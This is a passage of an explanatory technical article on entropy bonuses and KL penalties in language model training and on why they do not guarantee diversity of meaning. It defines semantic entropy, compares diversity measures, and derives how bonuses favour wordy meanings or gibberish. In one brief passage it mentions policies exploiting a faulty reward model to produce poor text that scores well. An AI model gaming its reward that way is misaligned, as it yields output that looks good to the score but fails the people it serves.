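# What entropy and KL penalties guarantee about diversity of meaning in language model outputs

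## Entropy bonuses, KL penalties and the loss of diversity they are meant to prevent

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties are terms that developers add to a language model's training objective. An entropy bonus raises the objective when the model's choices are uncertain. A KL penalty lowers it when the model departs from a fixed reference model, usually a copy saved before that stage of training began. One of their purposes is to maintain variety, because a model trained only to score well tends to give the same few answers repeatedly. Developers compute both terms from the probabilities of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, but a user who wants variety usually wants answers that differ in what they say.

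### How a model writes, and what training changes

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained has 50,257 of them. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, is therefore a product:

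π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.

Developers shape this distribution in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same objective to prompts paired with good responses, which teaches the model to imitate those responses. Neither stage involves scoring text that the model itself writes.

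Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that step. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Human labellers compared pairs of summaries, and a second model, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to score any summary. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the policy so that its summaries scored higher.

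Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy π directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a separate reward model. This works because the quantity β log π(y | x) − β log π₀(y | x) can stand in for the reward, where π₀ is the reference model and β is a positive constant. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) restates this fact.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a check, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or running a program against tests. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples several responses to one prompt and updates the model according to their relative rewards (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*).

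### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a distribution p measures how spread out it is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. With two possible outcomes, entropy reaches its maximum of log 2, or 0.693 nats, when each has probability 0.5. It is 0.325 nats when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and zero when one outcome is certain.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

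KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model π₀ gives two outcomes probability 0.5 each and the trained policy π gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then KL(π‖π₀) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.368 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives a different value, KL(π₀‖π) = 0.5 log (0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log (0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats.

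Most papers call KL(π‖π₀) the reverse KL and KL(π₀‖π) the forward KL, but Mao and colleagues call KL(π‖π₀) "forward". Ordinary RLHF and RLVR penalize KL(π‖π₀). *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes this quantity as requiring too much computation to calculate exactly, so developers estimate it from the policy's outputs.

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when a policy stops producing an outcome entirely. If the policy in the example puts all its probability on the first outcome, the reverse KL is finite, at log 2 (0.693 nats), but the forward KL is infinite. Pretraining uses the forward direction, since maximising the likelihood of a corpus amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the corpus to the model, as *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows. Pretraining therefore heavily penalises a model for ruling out any text that people write.

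This asymmetry is the basis for a rule of thumb that reverse KL is "mode-seeking" (it favours one peak of a distribution) and forward KL is "mass-covering". The rule fits some RLVR experiments, such as those in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), where a reverse-KL term produced a single style of solution and a forward-KL term produced several. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, warn against applying the rule directly to reinforcement learning. Once the objective includes a reward, the KL penalty also helps determine the target distribution, and under common settings that target can be narrow with either direction of KL.

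### From single tokens to whole outputs

Entropy applies to the next token and also to the whole output. Token entropy is the uncertainty of the next-token distribution at one position. Sequence entropy is the uncertainty of the distribution over complete outputs. A chain rule connects them:

H(π; x) = E [ Σₜ H(π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)) ]

The sequence entropy is the sum of the token entropies along an output, averaged over the policy's outputs. Suppose every output has two tokens. The first is "yes" or "no" with equal probability. After "yes" the second token is certain, and after "no" it is one of two equally likely tokens. The first position contributes log 2, and the second contributes half of log 2 on average. The total is 1.04 nats, which is also the entropy calculated directly from the probabilities of the three possible outputs, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

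The KL divergence between two policies adds up over positions in the same way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the software subtracts a penalty at each generated token, equal to β times the difference between log π and log π₀ for that token. The reward is normally given once, at the end.

Training logs usually report average entropy per token, which Mao and colleagues point out differs from both the sum over a response and the entropy of the final answers. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a study of models that translate questions into database queries, reports that the entropy of a Gemma 4 model trained without a KL penalty fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. If those figures are averages per token, the sequence entropy of a 100-token output fell from roughly 40 nats to roughly 10. Ten nats is still the entropy of a uniform choice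 among some 22,000 different texts. A log can therefore show a collapse in entropy while the model can still produce thousands of distinct strings, and neither the per-token figure nor the sequence figure measures how many different meanings those strings express.

### The two objectives

With a reward r(x, y) for each output, the objective with an entropy bonus is

maximise E[r(x, y)] + α H(π)

and the objective with a KL penalty is

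maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

The weights α and β set how much reward training will trade for an extra nat of entropy or a one-nat reduction in divergence. Many developers use both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. For example, the PPO baseline in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference model and an entropy bonus to encourage exploration.

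The terms are close relatives. Expanding the logarithm in the definition of KL gives

−KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + E[log π₀(y | x)]

where the average on the right runs over outputs from the policy. A KL penalty of weight β is therefore an entropy bonus of the same weight plus a reward for writing what the reference model finds likely. If the reference model is uniform, the second part is a constant and only the entropy bonus remains. The two-outcome example confirms it: log 2 − 0.325 = 0.368, the reverse KL found above.

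### What the terms were first for

The entropy bonus is much older than large language models. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Williams and Peng used one in 1991 to counter a known weakness of policy gradient methods, which tend to reduce a policy's uncertainty during training and can settle early on a poor solution. Once the policy stops trying an action, training produces no more data on whether that action is better.

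In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) tested why an entropy bonus helps. Their agent moved on a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another, and they computed the gradient exactly to remove sampling noise. About a quarter of the starting points still led to the worse corner. With an entropy bonus that shrank during training, none did. The bonus changed the shape of the objective so that a policy stuck at the worse corner had directions in which it could improve. Entropy was a means to a higher reward here, and the final agent did not need to visit both corners.

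Researchers introduced KL penalties to text generation for other reasons. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on existing melodies, then tuned a copy with rewards for obeying rules of music theory. The rules did not fully define good music, so the penalty kept the copy close to what the network had learned from real tunes. Ziegler and colleagues used the same method on GPT-2. They wrote that the penalty acted as an entropy bonus, kept the policy among texts on which the reward model's scores were still valid, and kept the writing coherent, which mattered because they had asked their labellers to judge only style.

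In RLHF, the standard reason for a KL penalty is still to protect against a faulty reward. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so a strongly optimised policy can produce badly written text that scores well. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) and the 2026 textbook both give this as the purpose of the KL term.

### How diversity joined the list

Early work treated diversity as a welcome by-product of the KL penalty. Jaques and colleagues noted that their KL term includes an entropy term, which they called ideal for music, text and molecules, where variety among samples matters. Without the entropy term, the best policy under their objective would have been deterministic. Stiennon and colleagues described the hoped-for effect in terms that later work repeated, saying that the KL term acts as an entropy bonus for the policy, "deterring it from collapsing to a single mode".

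In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue from theory that if the objective is reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. This happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With a KL penalty, the objective becomes approximating a whole distribution, which is the reference model reweighted by reward. They conclude that this explains how such training can maintain "the fluency and diversity" of the original model. They mention perplexity (how predictable the text is), entropy and the frequency of repetitions as measures of lost diversity. These are all statistics of the text, so a model that always made the same recommendation in varied wording could do well on each.

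Later papers make stronger claims. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) calls KL regularisation a "diversity-preserving mechanism", provided the base model is reasonably capable, and adds that it somewhat reduces training accuracy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states in a section heading that KL and entropy regularisation prevent mode collapse, but it proves only that the best policy gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference model does. A policy can meet this weak condition while giving one action a probability of 0.999997 and three others one in a million each, and nearly every sample from it would be the same answer.

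Two reviews from 2026 distinguish token-level variety from other kinds of diversity more carefully. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists token entropy and the diversity of complete responses as separate quantities with separate uses. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, observe that a model with varied token choices can still produce many versions of a solution that all follow one strategy. This observation shows that variety in tokens and variety in strategies can differ, but not by how much at a given level of entropy or KL, which is a mathematical question.

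### The question in exact form

The weights α and β do not fix how much entropy or divergence a trained model ends up with, so it is cleaner to start from the values reached and ask what they imply. Using the same entropy bonus coefficient, the developers of the reasoning model *Magistral* (2025) saw entropy fall on a mathematics dataset and rise excessively on a mixture of mathematics and code. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL values, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a target such as 8 nats.

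For example, a user might ask for one suggestion for a free afternoon, and four suggestions would be acceptable: visit a museum (A), walk in the park (B), cook something new (C) or call an old friend (D). The reference model gives these meanings the following probabilities.

| Meaning | Probability under the reference model |
|---|---|
| A | 0.60 |
| B | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 |

Each meaning has a great many phrasings. "Why not see a museum?" and "You could spend a few hours at a museum" are different outputs with the same meaning, and the probability of A is the sum over all such phrasings:

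P(A) = Σ π(y | x), over every output y that means A

The same sum gives P(B), P(C) and P(D), and the entropy of these four probabilities is the semantic entropy. Training changes π and therefore the four sums, but the entropy bonus and the KL penalty are calculated from the probabilities of individual outputs y, before these are summed by meaning. If we know a trained policy's sequence entropy H(π), or its divergence KL(π‖π₀) from the reference model, what can we conclude about P(A), P(B), P(C) and P(D)?

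## How diversity of meaning is defined and measured

Counting meanings requires a rule for when two outputs mean the same thing. The rule defines a meaning partition if it places every possible output in exactly one group. As *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) points out, the rule must be an equivalence relation to do this. That means every output matches itself, if y matches z then z matches y, and if y matches z and z matches w then y matches w.

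The right partition depends on its purpose. Suppose a user asks a model for a very short story in which a child adds the numbers from 1 to 10, with a lesson at the end. The model writes four stories.

| Story | Child's answer | Method | Lesson | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | Adds one number at a time | Patience pays | Wins a bet |
| 2 | 55 | Pairs 1 with 10, 2 with 9 and so on | Practice pays | Wins a bet |
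| 3 | 55 | Pairs 1 with 10, 2 with 9 and so on | Patience pays | Opens a locked chest |
| 4 | 45 | Adds one number at a time, forgets the 10 | Practice pays | Fails a test |

Someone checking the arithmetic would group stories 1, 2 and 3 because they share a final answer. A teacher collecting solution methods would group 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. A reader interested in what the stories claim would group 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. An editor would count three plots.

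Researchers define difference in meaning differently for different tasks. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) treats two answers to a factual question as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates correct solutions to a mathematics problem when they use different techniques, set the problem up differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one.

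### Semantic entropy and the effective number of meanings

For any partition, the semantic entropy is

H_sem = −Σ P(m) log P(m), over every meaning m

In the free-afternoon example, the reference model's probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 contribute 0.306, 0.347, 0.230 and 0.150 to the entropy, for a total of 1.03 nats. The effective number of meanings is e^1.03, or about 2.8, so the four meanings are only as diverse as 2.8 equally likely ones. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity, as Friedman and Dieng note in *The Vendi Score* (2022).

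Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with a question about the capital of France. A model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the effective number falls from about 2.6 strings to 1.4 meanings. Merging groups never raises semantic entropy, so a value is hard to interpret without knowing how the answers were grouped.

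Semantic entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the meanings are. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses an older division of diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items fall among them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Semantic entropy depends on variety and balance but not on disparity. Replacing "cook something new" with "visit a gallery" would leave the result at 1.03 nats, provided the partition still separated galleries from museums.

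In practice, nobody can add up the probabilities of every phrasing, so researchers estimate these quantities from samples. Ten samples from the reference model have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of not including D. Small samples therefore tend to miss rare meanings, even with a perfect partition.

### Measures that compare texts

The oldest measures compare the texts directly, without using partitions. One is the distinct n-gram score, which divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of outputs by the total number. This score can be higher for two wordings of one suggestion than for two opposite pieces of advice. "Visit a museum" and "go see some exhibits" contain five two-word runs, all different, so they score 1.0. "Walk in the park" and "never walk in the park" contain seven, but only four distinct ones, so they score 0.57.

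Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences between outputs, has the same weakness. In an example from *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025), four near-identical rewordings of a sentence about a couple, a dog and a park received a better diversity score than a set in which one sentence had the couple leave the dog behind.

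Mean embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning rather than wording. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar content vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and the distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. The score is the average distance over all pairs of outputs.

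This average can be the same for sets of outputs with different numbers of meanings. Suppose two outputs share one meaning, two share another, and the distance is 0 within a meaning and 1 between meanings. Four of the six pairs are at distance 1, so the mean is 0.67. Four outputs with four different meanings, each 0.67 from the others, have the same mean. Embedding distance can also depend on features other than meaning, such as notation. Lee and colleagues show three solutions to one mathematics problem. Two use the same method with different algebra, but their embeddings are further apart than those of a pair that uses different methods with similar notation.

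The Vendi score also starts from pairwise similarities but produces an effective number. Take three outputs: "Why not see a museum?" (M1), "You could spend a few hours at a museum" (M2) and "Take a walk in the park" (W). With invented similarities, the matrix K might be:

| | M1 | M2 | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| M2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| W | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The next step is to divide every entry by the number of outputs, here three, and compute the eigenvalues of the result. The eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to 1, so they act as the shares of independent "directions" in the set. Here they are 0.66, 0.31 and 0.03. Their entropy is 0.75 nats, so the Vendi score is e^0.75, or 2.1. If the similarities were exactly 1 within a meaning and 0 between meanings, the eigenvalues would be 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score would be 1.9, the same as the effective number of meanings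 for shares of two thirds and one third.

Real similarities are rarely this clear-cut, and small differences between paraphrases add up to a higher score. Sixteen differently worded suggestions of a museum, each with similarity 0.8 to the others, have a Vendi score of 2.7. Although all sixteen have the same meaning, their score is close to the reference model's 2.8 effective meanings.

### Measures that sort outputs into groups

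Entailment-based clustering sorts sampled answers into groups. In the method of Kuhn and colleagues, the software draws several answers to a question and joins each one to the question. A small language model trained for natural language inference then classifies whether one answer implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and repeats the test in the other direction. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups. Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of clustering in the 2024 journal version of this work, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) summarises.

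When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs by hand, the entailment test was 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Such questions usually have short answers, and longer outputs are harder to group by meaning. "Visit a museum and have lunch there" implies "visit a museum", but not the reverse, so a test that requires entailment in both directions puts them in different groups. Ten essays making the same argument with different supporting details could end up in ten groups. A classifier's results may also fail to form an equivalence relation, in which case the groups depend on the order in which outputs are compared.

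Other ways of forming the groups are not clearly better. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares three methods with human groupings: entailment judged by a large language model, entailment judged by a smaller specialised model, and clustering of embeddings. Agreement scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and no method scored highest on every measure. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to test entailment and reports that semantic entropy is consistent across different choices of that model.

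*NoveltyBench* groups equivalent outputs using a classifier trained on human judgements of equivalence, and its main score is the number of groups among k samples. For the free-afternoon example with a perfect classifier, the expected number of groups among ten samples is 3.0. Classifier errors can distort this count considerably. If each comparison had an independent 20% chance of a false match, a new output that differed in meaning from nine existing groups would have an 87% chance of wrongly joining one of them. The count would then understate diversity most for the most varied models.

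For problems with a checkable result, the simplest partition is by final answer. It is easy to compute and requires little judgement, but it ignores differences in method, so five correct solutions that use different methods count as one answer. It also counts each different wrong answer separately. Counting distinct answers gives rare and common ones the same weight. Suppose a policy suggests the museum 97% of the time and each of the other three activities 1% of the time. A thousand samples would almost certainly include all four, although the effective number of meanings is only 1.2.

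Many papers on reasoning use pass@k as evidence of diversity. If each sample is correct with probability q, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct is

1 − (1 − q)^k

and pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems. If D were the only acceptable suggestion for the free afternoon, the reference model's pass@10 would be 40%. A policy that suggested D 99% of the time would have a pass@10 of almost 100% and very little diversity. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore reports the mean success rate beside this kind of coverage, to distinguish a model that solves new problems from one that solves the same problems more often.

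Lee and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO raised pass@32 from 66.5% to 71.7%, while the average number of different methods among 16 correct solutions fell from 1.96 to 1.76.

A large language model can also judge diversity, given a prompt that describes the kind of difference that matters, but such judges have their own biases. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more diverse, it chose the second set in 87% of cases, even though they had randomly swapped the order. They then had it score each set separately on a five-point scale and averaged the scores over five runs. Its choices then agreed with those of human annotators 80.6% of the time on average.

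### How well the measures agree with people

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, designed a test in which the correct ranking was known in advance. They asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content. The same workers then chose one of their responses and reworded it five times. A good measure of diversity of meaning should separate the sets of different responses from the sets of rewordings. The results below give the share of sets that each measure classified correctly with its best threshold. Guessing would get 50% right.

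| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Mean distance, Sentence-BERT embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Tevet and Berant also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's token choices are. For three-word prompts, the rank correlation with temperature was 0.91 for the distinct n-gram score but only 0.79 for human ratings of diversity. They took this as a hint that temperature mostly changes the form of a text, not its content.

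More recent work on the larger dataset they released shows embeddings doing well. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), Sentence-BERT correctly classifies 89.7% of the sets of prompt completions. A new measure, based on how improbable each output is to a language model with the earlier ones in its context, reaches 84.6%.

However, distinguishing five ideas from five versions of one idea is an easy test. Lee and colleagues asked whether existing measures could also detect a single additional solution method. The measures did well when one set of solutions used one method and the other used two, but their accuracy dropped substantially for two methods against three and for three against four. These finer comparisons are more relevant to training, because a policy usually loses meanings gradually. Under these measures, rewording alone was enough to push solutions with the same method further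 apart than solutions with different methods.

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on sentences from Wikipedia, using the topic of the source article as a stand-in for meaning. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives. Averaged over variety, balance and disparity, the rank correlation with the correct order was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, which computes an entropy from a graph of the embeddings. Some results changed with the embedding model. Topic is also a coarse stand-in for meaning, since two sentences about the same topic can make opposite claims.

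The benchmark for all these measures is human judgement, which is uncertain. In Lee and colleagues' study, two annotators judged whether the solutions in each of 80 pairs used the same method, and they agreed on 64 pairs. A GPT-5.2 judge's verdicts matched the final labels on 85% of all pairs. They differed from the labels on only two of the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, which implies that they differed on ten of the other 16.

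*NoveltyBench* had less success with its smaller classifier. The paper reports the classifier's accuracy on 100 test pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. Word-overlap scores and BERTScore, an embedding-based similarity measure, did worse than the classifier.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that people agreed much less about diversity of genre, tone and style than about quality. An automated judge agreed with the combined human verdict slightly more than individual people agreed with each other. This does not show that the judge is better than a person, because combining several ratings removes some individual noise.

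### Similarities that a measure was not built to find

Diversity measures can also be accurate about one property and miss another that readers would notice. According to *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, researchers had judged diversity-preserving training methods mainly by vocabulary and embeddings. The study examines two other patterns in fiction: the emotional arc, or how the mood changes over a story, and the type of opening. Models trained with such methods still lost diversity in both. The study's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences implicit in the data.

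A story about a sailor and a story about a baker can share few words, have distant embeddings and follow different plots, yet both open with the weather and move from grief to reconciliation. Even a perfect partition by plot would count them as two meanings. A high score is therefore evidence of diversity in the property measured, but a claim about diversity in general would need evidence on many properties.

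### One prompt or many, all outputs or good ones

A measure can use many outputs for one prompt or one output for each of many prompts. If the same partition applies to every prompt, a simple identity connects the two:

pooled semantic entropy = average semantic entropy within a prompt + mutual information between prompt and meaning

The mutual information is zero if every prompt produces the same distribution of meanings. Suppose half of the prompts ask for detective stories and half for romances, and a model opens every detective story with dialogue and every romance with the weather. The pooled entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the entropy within each prompt is zero, so someone who asks for another detective story always gets the same kind of opening. If the model instead chose evenly between the two openings for every prompt, the pooled entropy would still be 0.69 nats, but all of it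 would be within prompts. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty act on the distribution for each prompt, so the rest of the analysis mostly concerns diversity within a prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite earlier work by Kirk and colleagues that found RLHF reduced diversity both within and across prompts.

Measured diversity can also fall because a model makes fewer mistakes, since mistakes are often varied. Suppose a model gives the one correct answer to a problem half the time and spreads the other half evenly over ten wrong answers. The effective number of answers is 6.3. If training raises the correct share to 95%, the effective number falls to 1.4, although the model has only become more accurate. To separate a drop in errors from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues compute mean embedding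 distance for the Olmo 3 models once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones.

Measures that ignore quality can give nonsense high scores. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked a model for grammatical but nonsensical sentences, the mean embedding distance rose from 26.8 to 42.0 on their scale. Human raters made the opposite error in Tevet and Berant's pilot study. They gave low diversity scores to varied but badly written sets, so the final questionnaire told raters to ignore quality.

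Some measures combine quality and diversity. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) extends the Vendi score with quality scores for individual items. *NoveltyBench* assumes a user who reads outputs in order and continues after each with probability 0.8. An output that repeats an earlier meaning scores 0, and one with a new meaning scores between 1 and 10 according to a reward model. Among the models it tested, the small Llama 3.2 1B produced the most distinct meanings, with 6.7 in ten samples compared with 2.9 for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o had the higher combined score, 3.3 compared with 2.8.

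## What an entropy bonus guarantees

Under any meaning partition, choosing an output amounts to choosing a meaning m and then a wording for it. The probability of an output is therefore the product of two probabilities:

π(y | x) = P(m) × π(y | x, m)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides and averaging over the policy's outputs splits the sequence entropy into two parts:

H(output) = H(meaning) + H(wording given meaning)

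The first part is the semantic entropy. The second is the wording entropy, the uncertainty about the phrasing once we know the meaning, averaged over meanings. In the example about the capital of France, the three strings had an entropy of 0.94 nats and the two meanings had 0.33. The remaining 0.62 nats (the figures are rounded separately) comes from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris". An entropy bonus rewards the total, so a nat of wording entropy increases the bonus as much as a nat of semantic entropy.

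### The floor under semantic entropy

The average wording entropy cannot exceed the wording entropy of the meaning that has the most. This gives a floor:

semantic entropy ≥ sequence entropy − largest wording entropy of any meaning

The floor is often zero. Suppose one policy chooses evenly among four meanings with 16 phrasings each, and another always expresses the same meaning but chooses evenly among 64 phrasings. Both choose evenly among 64 outputs, so they have the same sequence entropy, log 64 or 4.16 nats, and receive the same entropy bonus. The floor is 4.16 − 2.77 = 1.39 nats for the first policy and 4.16 − 4.16 = 0 for the second. In both cases, it equals the actual entropy over meanings.

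Sequence entropy alone cannot give a better lower bound on diversity of meaning. If one meaning has enough phrasings to account for all of a policy's sequence entropy, another policy could have the same sequence entropy while expressing only that meaning.

Most meanings have enough phrasings to keep sequence entropy high on their own. A paragraph with 20 places where either of two synonyms would fit has 2²⁰ versions, about a million, and choosing evenly among them gives 13.9 nats of entropy. Choosing evenly among four meanings adds only 1.39 nats. A policy could go from making four recommendations equally often to making only one, and make up the lost sequence entropy by varying two more pairs of synonyms.

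The floor on semantic entropy is useful when the format restricts wording. If a model must reply with a single letter, each meaning has one phrasing, so the wording entropy is zero and the entropy bonus is a bonus on semantic entropy. If the format allows at most 16 phrasings per meaning, a policy with 3.5 nats of sequence entropy must have at least 0.73 nats of semantic entropy, or about 2.1 effective meanings.

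The decomposition also implies that semantic entropy can never exceed sequence entropy. A policy with 0.5 nats of sequence entropy has at most about 1.6 effective meanings, and if sequence entropy falls to nearly zero, diversity of meaning must collapse too. An entropy bonus can prevent this extreme case. For long outputs, the limit is rarely low enough to matter, because even small token entropies add up to a large sequence entropy.

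### The best policy under an entropy bonus

Any policy with a given entropy must be at least as diverse as the floor. The policy that maximises reward plus the bonus might be more diverse than that, so that policy is worth deriving.

Suppose the reward depends only on meaning. Let r(m) be the reward for meaning m and N(m) its number of phrasings. The wording entropy of a meaning is highest when all its phrasings are equally likely, and it then equals log N(m). Since wording does not affect the reward, the best policy spreads its probability evenly over the phrasings of each meaning. The only remaining choice is how much probability to give each meaning, and the objective becomes

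maximise Σ P(m) [r(m) + α log N(m)] + α H(meaning)

The last term is a true bonus on semantic entropy. However, the objective also contains an extra reward of α log N(m), which is larger for meanings that have more phrasings. The solution is

P(m) = N(m) exp(r(m)/α) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If all meanings have equally many phrasings, the entropy bonus favors diversity of meaning. In the free-afternoon example, four equally good suggestions with equally many phrasings would each get 25%, which is more varied than the reference model, where the museum gets 60%. Without the bonus, a policy that always suggested the museum would score just as well as the even one.

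But phrasing counts are rarely equal. If two equally good meanings have 10 and 1,000 phrasings, the target distribution gives them probabilities of 10/1,010 and 1,000/1,010, or about 1% and 99%. The effective number of meanings is 1.06. The bonus has concentrated the outputs on one meaning, even though the reward is the same for both. Changing α does not help, because the factor exp(r(m)/α) is equal for the two meanings and cancels.

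The same effect can make a worse answer more common than a better one. If the meaning with 10 phrasings has a reward of 1 and the meaning with 1,000 phrasings has a reward of 0.9, then with α = 0.05 the worse meaning gets 93% of the probability. In general, a meaning with a hundredth as many phrasings as another is equally likely only if its reward is higher by α log 100, or about 4.6α.

The number of ways to phrase an answer grows exponentially with its length, since each optional word doubles the count. When the length isn't fixed, the entropy bonus therefore favours meanings that can be elaborated over those that people normally express in a few words.

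### Why strong bonuses can produce nonsense

Meaningless strings also count towards the entropy, and they far outnumber sensible answers. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are 50,257¹⁰⁰ possible 100-token outputs, nearly all of them gibberish. The logarithm of that number is 1,082 nats. Suppose e⁵⁰ of these outputs are correct and have a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. In the target distribution, the logarithm of the total weight is 50 + 1/α for correct answers and about 1,082 for gibberish.

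When the coefficient α is 0.0009, the first number is 1,161 and almost every output from the best policy is correct. Raising α to 0.0011 lowers that number to 959, and almost every output becomes gibberish.

*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a sudden change of this kind in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by RLVR with an ordinary entropy bonus. With a coefficient of 0.005, entropy had risen sharply by step 40. The distribution over the first token was nearly uniform, almost every later position also had high entropy, and the model wrote meaningless text instead of solutions. This did not happen with a coefficient of 0.001.

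The calculation above does not fully explain their result, because their bonus uses the average entropy per token, not the sum. Even with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the average cannot exceed 12.2 nats, so with a coefficient of 0.005 the bonus for complete gibberish is at most 0.06, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. A policy that solved even a tenth of the problems would score better than one that wrote gibberish. Gibberish is therefore not the best policy under the objective, and the explosion in this experiment came from the training process.

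Jiang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty grows because one unlikely token puts the model in an unfamiliar context, where its next choice is less certain. Long outputs give this process many chances to start. Their training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, may also contribute. It relies on relative rewards, so a question provides no reward signal when all its responses are right or all are wrong, but the entropy bonus still applies at every step.

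In Jiang and colleagues' main comparison, an entropy bonus barely changed average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, which was 44.2% without the bonus and 44.5% with it. They then designed a selective version that counts only the most probable tokens, applies only at the most uncertain positions, and pulls entropy towards its initial level instead of always upwards. This version reached 46.1%. Restricting the bonus to probable tokens excludes most of the gibberish, but two common synonyms are both probable tokens, so the bonus still rewards variety in wording.

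### Connectives and content in a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a long passage of working, before they give a final answer. Much of the uncertainty in this passage is about words such as "wait", "so" and "thus". *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) separates this uncertainty from the rest.

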